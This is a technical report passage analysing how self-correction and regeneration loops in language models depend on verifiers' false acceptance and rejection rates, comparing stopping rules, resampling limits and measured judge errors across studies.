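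Rates can also depend on how an answer became wrong. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models look for bugs in competition programs for up to 100 turns, showing them only the current code. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote whole files at temperature zero, programs that started out correct had a repair rate of 4.0% per turn and a damage rate of 16.5%. Programs that started out wrong had rates of 10.1% and 7.3%. The first pair implies a final accuracy of about 20% and the second about 58%, so no single pair of rates describes this loop.

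Damage was worse when the model fixed one bug at a time. Among programs that started out correct, again, it broke 29.3% of the correct ones per turn and repaired 6.2% of the broken ones. Some loops never settled and kept adding and removing the same changes. A few alternated between a correct and an incorrect version, so the result depended on which turn came last. Wang-Lin and colleagues could stop Qwen2.5-7B from editing by shifting its internal activations away from a direction associated with buggy code. This preserved every correct program but repaired none of the incorrect ones.

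Reitich tested the chaining assumption by multiplying the rates for two successive operations and comparing the product with the measured two-step result. In one test on new problems, pooled rates missed the final accuracy by 12.1 points on a set of linear equations and by 10.7 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. The recursion is therefore useful for seeing whether a loop's accuracy is rising or falling, but predicting its accuracy after five rounds requires data from later rounds.

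### A good verifier that nobody consults

In another run, Wu and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-3B with a much better verifier, a process reward model trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions. Its J on GSM8K was 0.805, but accuracy still fell from 0.727 to 0.097 after five rounds of fixed revision.

Fixed revision doesn't use the verifier's verdict, so even a good verifier could not have prevented this. A stopping rule that used the verdicts and was given the true rates scored 0.663, still six points below leaving every answer unchanged. One possible reason is that the rule treats repeated votes as independent evidence. A process reward model gives the same score each time, so eight votes contain no more information than one.

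### The rise and fall over six rounds

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues limited the first answers to 256 tokens, which cut many of them short. Accuracy on 300 GSM8K questions rose from 0.45 to 0.87 after two rounds of revision, then fell to 0.12 by round six. In a control that sampled fresh answers each time, accuracy stayed between 0.47 and 0.85.

The researchers caused both the rise and the fall in this curve. The early gain came from finishing truncated answers, and the collapse came after they began altering the reviser's copy of the question in round three. With fixed rates and c + d below 1, accuracy moves steadily toward its final level, so a peak in the middle means that the rates changed.

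The experiment shows that a helpful loop can turn harmful if its inputs go wrong, and that fixing the number of rounds doesn't prevent this, but it doesn't show that ordinary revision eventually collapses. The comparison with resampling is also weaker than it looks. Fresh answers to altered questions would presumably have collapsed too, so the control seems to have kept the original questions.

### VRR-Stop: revise only if it should help

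Wu and colleagues' first remedy, VRR-Stop, decides separately for each answer whether another revision is worth the risk. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, estimate the initial accuracy and the four rates. The verifier's error rates come from repeated votes on unlabelled answers, and the repair and damage rates from at most 300 labelled pairs of answers before and after revision.
2. Ask the verifier about the current answer eight times.
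3. Update b, the estimated chance that the answer is correct. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/a, and each rejection multiplies them by r/(1 − a).
4. Calculate the expected gain from one more revision, (1 − b)c − b·d. If it is positive, revise. Otherwise, return the answer.
5. After a revision, set b to b(1 − d) + (1 − b)c and go back to step 2, for up to five rounds.

The gain is positive only when b is below c/(c + d), the accuracy that repeated rewriting approaches, which is one third in the running example. The odds that the first answer is correct start at 4 to 1. Each acceptance multiplies them by four, and each rejection divides them by four. Four acceptances and four rejections leave b at 80%, so the answer stands. Three acceptances and five rejections lower b to 20%, so the system revises. The revised answer starts at 32%, so it needs five acceptances out of eight to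 stand.

The rule looks only one round ahead, so it can be too cautious. If the verifier voted only once in the example, a rejection would leave b at 50%. VRR-Stop would then never revise, and accuracy would stay at 0.800. The simple loop that releases accepted answers loses accuracy in the first round but eventually reaches 0.851. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) treats the number of rounds as an optimal stopping problem, in which each further round has to justify the cost of another model call. It reports that its policies are considerably more cost-efficient than earlier ones.

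On the 500 stress questions for Qwen2.5-3B, VRR-Stop scored 0.722 with an average of 0.72 revisions. Wu and colleagues emphasise its 60.6-point lead over fixed five-round revision, but never revising scored 0.700, which is already a 58.4-point lead. The 2.2-point difference between VRR-Stop and no revision has a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so it may be due to chance.

Even this small gain seems partly due to an estimation error. The label-free method underestimated how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, so a mixed vote counted as stronger evidence that the answer was correct. This led to fewer revisions, which helps when revision is so harmful. When the researchers estimated the error rates from labelled data, the same rule scored 0.690.

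### Why it collapsed with an uninformative verifier

When Llama-3-8B judged its own answers, VRR-Stop scored 0.223, although 80.3% of the first answers were correct. This is the near-random verifier described earlier, with a J of 0.03.

The label-free method assumes the votes come from two groups of answers and tries to separate them by how many votes each answer gets. Here the two groups looked almost identical. With 300 answers, the method estimated a false rejection rate of 7.7%, but the true rate was 60.9%. More data made the estimate worse, since it had been 27% with 120 answers.

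Revision is worthwhile only when b is below about 5%. With this verifier, a correct answer typically gets three of the eight votes. Under the true rates, those votes carry almost no information, so b stays at about 80%. Even eight rejections would leave it above 70%, so the system would never revise. The estimated rates imply that a correct answer should win more than 90% of its votes, so three votes lower b to about 0.2% and the system revises. In this setting, revision ruined 94% of correct answers.

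In Wu and colleagues' formula, the error lowers the estimated chance that an answer is correct, although they write that it inflates the estimate. Only a lower estimate could have caused the extra revisions.

A large estimation error is harmless if it doesn't change the decision. For Mistral-7B, the estimated false acceptance rate was off by 66 percentage points, but the rule scored 0.463, close to the 0.467 it would have scored with the true rates. However, even with the true rates, the rule did worse than no revision, which scored 0.507.

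### VRR-Guard: replace an answer only on a clear margin

The second remedy, VRR-Guard, doesn't estimate any rates:

1. Keep the first answer as the current best and record how many of eight votes it gets.
2. Revise the latest answer and collect eight votes on the new version.
3. Replace the current best only if the new version has at least five more votes.
4. After the last round, return the current best, which may be an earlier version than the latest.

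No answer can get more than eight votes, so a first answer with four or more can't be beaten by the five votes needed to replace it. With the Llama verifier, a correct first answer often gets fewer than four votes, but a wrong answer rarely beats it by five. If the votes are independent, the chance of this happening is about 0.6% per round. VRR-Guard scored 0.793 with this verifier, one point below never revising. A version with no margin, which returned the answer with the most votes, scored about 0.34 on the same answers.

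The table compares both remedies with never revising. (Wu and colleagues give two values of J for the MATH-500 verifier and don't explain the difference.)

| Setting | J | Never revise | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 0.39 | 0.740 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 0.46 | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stress | 0.23 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B, stress | 0.18 | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
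| Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.03 | 0.803 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
| MATH-500 | 0.22 or 0.77 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| BFCL single calls | 0.07 | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.810 |

VRR-Stop clearly beat never revising only in the favourable setting, where revising every answer five times scored even higher, at 0.875. The damage rate there was so low that caution mostly prevented repairs. Repeated revision also did well in the voting experiment by Bilal and colleagues, where the majority answer kept recovering from errors over successive rounds, with few reversals.

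Wu and colleagues present VRR-Guard as a fallback for when the rates can't be estimated, but it matched or beat VRR-Stop in five of the seven settings. The comparison slightly favors VRR-Guard, because the researchers chose its five-vote margin after trying every margin from zero to eight on these same settings. VRR-Guard also takes more computation. When run for all five rounds, it needs five revisions and 48 votes for every question, whereas VRR-Stop often returns the first answer after eight votes.

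The researchers' full procedure would use a small labelled sample to check whether the verifier can tell correct answers from wrong ones, and would then use VRR-Stop or VRR-Guard accordingly. They tested each rule separately on saved answers and left switching between the rules during a run for future work.

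## What happens when answers are regenerated until the verifier accepts one?

A system can generate new answers until the verifier accepts one, instead of repeatedly rewriting the same answer. As in the experiments by Meir and colleagues, false acceptances then cause the lasting harm, because they end the search with a wrong answer.

Suppose the model solves a question with probability q on each attempt. An attempt produces a correct, accepted answer with probability q(1 − r) and a wrong, accepted one with probability (1 − q)a. The first accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

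q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a]

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 0.80 for a question the model solves half the time, 0.31 for one it solves a tenth of the time, and 0 for one it never solves. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is correct.

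### Later acceptances are less reliable

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model always solves 64, solves 32 half the time, and never solves the other 4. Regenerating until the same verifier accepts an answer gives 64 + 0.8 × 32, or 89.6 correct answers on average, compared with 84.8 after a single redraw. Using the model's average accuracy of 0.8 in the formula would overestimate this at 94.1, because each rejected answer leads to another attempt at the same question, which is probably harder than average.

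Of the answers the verifier accepts on the first attempt, 94.1% are correct. That share falls to 88% on the second attempt, 80% on the third and 71% on the fourth. Easy questions leave the loop early, so later attempts include a higher proportion of hard ones.

The same thing happened in programming experiments by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the much larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine whether programs were actually correct. For example, one task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They excluded tasks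 on which the original tests rejected correct programs, so the verifier's only errors were false acceptances.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. The share of passing programs that are correct is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited attempts. For some of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o however many times they resampled. The limits are calculated rather than observed, and some are uncertain. For example, Command Light, a small model, had no passing program for a substantial fraction of the HumanEval+ tasks even after 1,000 attempts per task.

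Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They scored a correct program as 1, no program as 0, and a wrong one as a loss of up to 8. When the loss from a wrong program was four times the gain from a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the score included no penalty for the attempts themselves. When the loss was large enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

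If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a correct one earns, another attempt raises the expected score only when more than 80% of the newly accepted answers are correct. In the 100-question example, the third attempt only breaks even, so two are enough. But if returning no answer scores as badly as returning a wrong one, further attempts never lower the expected score. The best limit on attempts also varied between models. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

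### The same tests, a different model

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed these programs and found what looks like the opposite trend. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because they have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed, which is the false acceptance rate (a).

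Suppose the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 90% of the time. With those false acceptance rates and no false rejections, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The verifier accepts a larger share of the strong model's wrong programs, but the strong model writes far fewer of them. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's.

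### How strict should the verifier be?

Many verifiers produce a score, and the system accepts any answer that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each point represents one threshold, with the share of wrong answers accepted (a) on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers accepted (1 − r) on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. A verifier that guesses at random stays on the diagonal between these corners, and J is a point's height above it.

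The odds that the first accepted answer is correct are the odds for a single attempt multiplied by (1 − r)/a. This ratio is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point. The table shows four verifiers on a question the model solves a tenth of the time.

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | First accepted answer correct | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
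| 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 100% | 16.7 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 31% | 3.8 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 22% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.09 | 53% | 52.6 |

With a single redraw, the first three verifiers would be equally useful and the fourth nearly useless. The fourth beats two of the others when attempts are unlimited, although it needs far more of them. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, prove that the shortfall from the best achievable accuracy shrinks linearly as J rises. Their formula also depends on the share of answers the verifier accepts, so two verifiers with the same J can still give very different results.

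As the threshold rises, the point on the ROC curve moves toward the bottom left corner. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that the slope of the curve at that corner determines the accuracy a system approaches as it uses stricter thresholds and more attempts. If the slope is 4, accuracy on a question with q = 0.1 cannot exceed 31%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy can reach 100%.

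Results from a few attempts don't show this limit, because they depend on the top right of the curve, where the verifier accepts almost everything. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K questions while Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B scored the answers. Accuracy was the same with either verifier when the system made few attempts, but differed clearly as the number of attempts grew.

Dorner and colleagues also tested their formulas on individual questions, using 1,000 scored answers for each, and the predictions were very accurate. But they used the same answers to estimate the ROC curves and simulate the results, so the match confirms the algebra more than it tests how well the formulas predict results for new answers.

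Best-of-N, or re-ranking, instead generates a fixed number of answers and returns the one the verifier scores highest. For the same average number of attempts, stopping at the first answer that scores above a suitable threshold is at least as accurate, provided the verifier's ROC curve is concave. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of attempts grows.

### A fixed number of attempts

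A real system has to stop somewhere. If it makes at most N attempts and returns nothing when the verifier rejects them all, the chance that it returns a correct answer is

S = [q(1 − r)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. The first bracket is the accuracy of an accepted answer, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N attempts. Iyengar derives the formula for a system that generates all N answers and picks an accepted one at random. This gives the same accuracy as stopping at the first accepted answer but takes more computation.

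The table gives the chance of returning a correct answer, in percent, when q = 0.1 and r = 0.2.

| Attempts allowed | No false acceptances | a = 2% | a = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 21.5 |
| 16 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 30.5 |
| 64 | 99.5 | 81.5 | 30.8 |

With few attempts, a verifier that passes 2% of wrong answers does almost as well as one that passes none. Iyengar proves that the difference is at most N × a × (1 − q), so it is small when N × a is small. With many attempts, each column approaches its own limit, 81.6% for a = 2% and 30.8% for a = 20%. A short trial could therefore make a verifier look almost perfect even if its false acceptances would dominate in a longer run.

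The best threshold also depends on N, the number of attempts allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, an agent resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt each. Accepting only patches that a language model scored above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again when the verifier rejected a correct patch. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses settings from a small labelled sample, used no verifier when one attempt was allowed, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more.

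The formula has to be applied to each question separately and the results averaged, as in the 100-question example. On a set of 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems, and even a perfect verifier couldn't have raised it.

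### Why asking the verifier again may not help

Checking each answer several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the false acceptance rate if the checks are independent. With a verifier that errs 20% of the time in each direction, a majority of nine such checks would err only 2% of the time. For a question with q = 0.1, that would raise the accuracy of the first accepted answer from 31% to 85%.

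The checks aren't independent, because they all judge the same answer. A wrong answer convincing enough to pass once will probably pass again. If the verdict never changes, as with the process reward model that Wu and colleagues used, accuracy stays at 31% even after nine checks. Repeated checks average out random variation between verdicts, but not errors caused by the answer itself.

Different verifiers can make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language model judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to questions from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. A single judge accepted about 51% of wrong answers on average, so only about 15% would have passed that many judges if the verdicts had been independent.

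The table compares one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such calls on MATH-500.

| | One call | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |

Voting reinforced the verdict most judges already gave, even when it was wrong. Extra judge calls lower a question's accuracy ceiling if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Using nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 questions, and overall accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

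On GPQA, the judges' disagreements about wrong answers were more useful. Nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64. Extra checks can help, but the gain has to be measured because it can't be calculated from the error rate of a single check.

### Retrying each step of a solution

A system can also regenerate individual steps instead of whole answers. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The model labels each step it proposes as correct or incorrect. It discards any step it labels incorrect and tries again from the same point. The researchers call this reflection, but it is closer to regeneration because the new attempt doesn't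 use the rejected one.

They analysed a simplified problem with n steps, unlimited retries, and no way to recover from a wrong step once the model accepts it. If each proposed step is correct with probability μ, the chance of solving the problem is

[μ(1 − r) / (μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)a)]^n

This is the formula for the first accepted answer, raised to the number of steps. Yu and colleagues proved that checking is at least as accurate as not checking if and only if r + a ≤ 1, with equal accuracy when r + a = 1. Since J = 1 − a − r, checking improves accuracy exactly when J is positive, as with a single redraw.

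Satisfying the bound guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. In one of the paper's examples, 80% of proposed steps are correct and the verifier has r = 0.3 and a = 0.2. Checking raises the chance of solving a ten-step problem from 11% to 50%. With r = a = 0.45, which also satisfies the bound, the chance would rise only to about 16%.

The proof assumes that a rejection doesn't change the odds for the next attempt. In practice, repeated rejections may mean that the model doesn't understand the step. For that case, Yu and colleagues derive a much stricter condition that guarantees an improvement. If the chance of proposing and accepting a correct step can halve with each retry, then with μ = 0.8 and a false acceptance rate of at most 20%, the first false rejection rate has to be below 8%. A verifier that fails this condition might still help, because the condition is sufficient but not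 necessary.

In the experiments, retrying improved accuracy on the harder problems for the models with 4 and 16 million parameters, but not for the smallest models. A high false rejection rate especially hurt the smallest multiplication model. The theorem allows unlimited retries, but a real model can run out of attempts before it accepts a correct step. Reinforcement learning then made the multiplication models reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from a generally better verifier.

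Yu and colleagues also tested a way to undo mistakes the verifier had accepted. If the model rejects several attempts in a row, it goes back and replaces an earlier step. In theory, this backtracking helps on long problems if the model is allowed enough attempts and rejects steps more often after a mistake than before one. Backtracking outperformed simple retrying on Sudoku, where a wrong number can produce a visible conflict later, but not on multiplication, where finding an earlier mistake means recalculating the previous steps.

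## How do real model judgements differ from random flips?

Random flips make false acceptances and false rejections equally common, occur at the same rate on easy and hard questions, and are independent from one check to the next. Measured model verdicts differ in all three ways, sometimes by enough to change whether a correction round helps.

### Most models accept too much

Three studies give enough detail to calculate a, r and J for models that judged their own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered a question, were shown their answer, judged whether it was correct, and then answered again. The questions came from TriviaQA and from MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*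 (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models to judge each solution as soon as they had written it and to try again if they rejected it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images.

| Verifier and task | False acceptance (a) | False rejection (r) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 68% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 50.4% | 5.0% | 0.45 |
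| Gemma 3 27B, MNLI "neutral" items | 33.9% | 45.3% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 34.1% | 9.8% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH-500 | 78.4% | 1.0% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-500 | 87.0% | 0% | 0.13 |
| Six vision models, medical images | 72.9% | 16.1% | 0.11 |

The last row averages five datasets, on which J ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. (Jin and colleagues give 71.0% as their overall false acceptance rate, slightly below the average of their dataset figures.)

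In every row but one, the verifier passes wrong answers far more often than it rejects correct ones, which a single accuracy figure does not show. The three Llama verifiers judged 80.2%, 81.8% and 80.0% of answers correctly, in the order of the table. A simulation with 20% flip noise would treat them as the same verifier, with a J of 0.60. The 8B model comes close to that, but Llama-3.1-70B reaches 80% by accepting almost every answer, which works because 77% of its first answers were correct.

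The model's perfect record on correct answers may be an error in the paper. In one table, the model accepted all 385 correct answers and 100 of the 115 wrong ones, which matches the reported accuracy of 80.0%. But in another table, ten correct answers went to a second attempt, and three became wrong. Both tables imply that the model accepted at least 87% of the wrong answers.

When verdicts are lenient, revision ruins fewer correct answers but also repairs fewer wrong ones than it would with random flips at the same overall error rate. Gemma misjudged about 18% of its TriviaQA answers. Suppose revision repairs a third of the wrong answers it receives and ruins half of the correct ones. If 18% of verdicts were flipped at random, accuracy would stay almost exactly at its starting value of 75.5%. With Gemma's actual error rates, it would rise by 1.9 points, because Gemma would send so few correct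 answers for revision.

The exception in the table is the set of 3,395 MNLI items on which Gemma was most likely to change its answer. Gemma endorsed 54.7% of its correct answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones, yet accuracy rose from 59.4% to 66.1%. After a rejection, it abandoned 40% of its correct answers and fixed about 65% of its wrong ones. With these rates, the one-round formula also gives 66.1%. Even a J of 0.21 can be enough if the model starts with many errors and fixes most of the ones it rejects.

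On TriviaQA, revisions followed the verdicts less closely. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, including 328 it had just judged correct. A simulation in which only rejected answers change would omit those 328 revisions.

### Newer models judging other models' work

Most of the verifiers in the table are small, and none was a frontier model in 2026. Newer models do better, at least when they judge work they didn't produce.

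*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) uses 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems. With several prompts combined, the open model GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the valid ones, which gives a J of 0.72. No other model in the comparison had a lower false rejection rate, so GPT-5.2, which missed only 5% of flawed proofs at high reasoning effort, has a J of at most 0.81. (The paper describes 14% as "well below" 5%, so one of the two figures may be a slip.) A prompt demanding extreme scepticism increased both the errors caught and the valid proofs rejected, while a prompt to look only for false lemmas had the opposite effect.

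Judges can also lean towards rejection. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares model judges with human experts who marked answers against a list of requirements. The Claude and Gemini judges made more than three false rejections for every false acceptance, while GPT-5.4 made about 1.3. But the experts passed roughly twice as many items as they failed, so there were more chances for a false rejection. The published pass rates suggest that GPT-5.4 passed about 15% of the items it should have failed and failed about 9% of those it should have passed, which gives a J of roughly 0.76. Measured by error rates, GPT-5.4 therefore leans slightly towards acceptance, while the other two still lean towards rejection.

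These tests do not cover the strongest models of late 2026 or measure a model that judges its own answer and then revises it. Gemini 3 Flash, in the diagram study described below, is the most recent model in this report whose verdicts were measured in that full loop. The other error rates come from older or smaller models.

### Errors collect on hard questions

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests fourteen model configurations on judging legal citations, some of which are much harder to assess than others. J is the recall minus the false positive rate.

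| Verifier | J, easy cases | J, hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best of the fourteen models on easy cases, but it falls well behind GPT-5.4 with reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard ones. The paper gives only one false positive rate per model, so the drop comes entirely from lower recall. Using a separate false positive rate for hard cases might make the drop larger or smaller.

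False rejections are also uneven across problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 verifiers with 15 answer-generating models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that verification in that study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Random flips would have produced the same rejection rate in both.

In the earlier set of 100 questions, the model always solves 64, solves 32 half the time, and never solves 4. We'll call the 64 easy and the other 36 hard. The model's first answers are right on all the easy questions and 16 of the hard ones. Suppose two verifiers each reject 16 of these 80 correct answers and accept 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so both have error rates of 20% and a J of 0.60. The first verifier spreads its false rejections evenly across the correct answers, as flip noise does, while the second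 makes most of them on hard questions.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct easy answers rejected, of 64 | 12.8 | 4 |
| Correct hard answers rejected, of 16 | 3.2 | 12 |
| Correct after one regeneration | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Correct after one revision | 83.2 | 78.8 |

Both methods fix 6.4 wrong answers with either verifier. When the verifier rejects a correct answer, regeneration never makes it wrong on easy questions but does so half the time on hard ones. The revision row uses assumed rates of 10% and 60%. With the second verifier, regeneration barely improves accuracy and revision lowers it.

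Flip noise can also be too pessimistic. If all 16 false rejections fell on easy questions, regeneration would reach 86.4. But the measured false rejections tend to fall on hard questions, which may also help explain the earlier shortfall in regeneration guided by GPT-4o's verdicts.

False acceptances also depend on which model wrote the answer, as Iyengar found with programs. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to verify GSM8K answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. Beyond 7 billion parameters, the differences were within the margin of error. In *Variation in Verification*, weak models made more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which are easy to catch. The rise may also come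 partly from the questions, since strong models make most of their mistakes on hard ones.

A stronger verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, but it also rejects some correct ones. On hard MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7B model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

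### A second check often repeats the first

Repeated checks of one answer tend to repeat the same errors, as the panels of judges did, and the problem is worse when a model checks its own work.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to accept their own errors by having all six of their models judge the same wrong answers, without saying which model had written them. Some verifiers accept more than others, and some models write more convincing errors, so the researchers adjusted for both. For every verifier, the odds of accepting an error were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when it had written the error itself. A verifier that accepts half of the comparable errors from other models would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

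Even when the first answer was hidden and the models answered again from scratch, 79.0% of the wrong answers came back the same as the original error or compatible with it. A verifier that accepts an answer when the two attempts agree passed between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. This is worse than asking the model whether its answer was right. Because errors repeat so often, a single new attempt could repair at most about a fifth of them.

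Larger models show a similar tendency. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked individual steps of mathematical solutions and was worst at catching errors in its own work. It also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from their own model family and from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a verifier in another family.

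*Legal Research Bench* finds no such leniency. Each judge agreed least with the human experts on answers from its own provider's models. When the judges disagreed with the experts, it was mostly by rejecting answers the experts had accepted rather than accepting ones they had rejected.

Kumaran and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why repeating the question adds little. They recorded Gemma's internal activations at the line break right after its answer, before any request to verify it. A simple classifier trained on those activations produced a score that correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's later verdict. They also blanked out the answer, which destroyed the model's ability to detect errors. Restoring the activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. The model had apparently formed most of its judgement before it was asked to verify the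 answer, so asking again would largely repeat the same judgement.

The activations also contained information that the verdict lacked. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right. The classifier ranked a successful revision above a failed one 61% of the time on TriviaQA and 86% of the time on the MNLI items, compared with 50% by chance.

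Repeated checks have some value. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model overlapped on 52.2% of the problems that either found, so each found problems the other had missed. Reviews by two different models overlapped less, at 37–46%. The paper does not test whether the reviewers' mistakes were correlated.

Jin and colleagues made a second look more useful by changing what the model looked for. In their method, MirageCheck, the model produces a rival answer without seeing the original, then turns the difference between the two into a specific question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without knowing either candidate, and the original answer stands only if the observation supports it. This cut false acceptance to 39.5% and doubled J to about 0.22. But the same figures imply that false rejection rose from 16% to 38%, so a revision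 method with a high damage rate might not benefit.

### Why accepted errors survive the loop

Jin and colleagues also ran a five-turn loop in which each verdict and its explanation became feedback for the next attempt. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end but had been accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

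False acceptances alone can't explain the drop in accuracy. If the loop repaired 1.5% to 5.9% of the wrong answers and accuracy still fell by 2.6 points, it must have made roughly 9% to 15% of the correct answers wrong. With verdicts from MirageCheck, accuracy finished at 41.27%, so better verdicts prevented the loss but didn't produce a real gain.

Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, studied models that edited drawings written in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. For example, a model asked to remove the teeth from a picture of a shark might remove the fins by mistake. In each round, a verifier scored the edit and gave advice. The loop ended as soon as an edit got a perfect score, or after five rounds. Eight people then rated the drawings.

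When Gemini 3 Flash judged its own edits from the code alone, it accepted 96.7% of the perfect ones, but only 68.3% of the edits it accepted were perfect. Accepting the rest ended the loop too early. For Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model, 30.2% of accepted edits were perfect. Calculating J also requires the share of all edits that were perfect. Another verifier in the study accepted every Gemini edit, and 60.1% of them were perfect. If the same share applies here, Gemini accepted about two thirds of its imperfect edits and had a J of about 0.29.

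Gemini gained most from better decisions about when to stop. It started with about 75 perfect edits out of 100, and advice from its own image-based verifier added only about two. A verifier that compared each drawing with versions people had already rated perfect, and gave a score but no advice, raised the total to as many as 85. This verifier is close to an oracle, so the result is more useful for showing how many perfect edits were lost to false acceptance than as a practical method.

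The study also included a verifier that always replied that the edit had not been made, which gives it a J of zero. With this verifier, Qwen still improved from 20–24 perfect edits to 28–30. Gemini got worse because it started with many more correct edits to lose.

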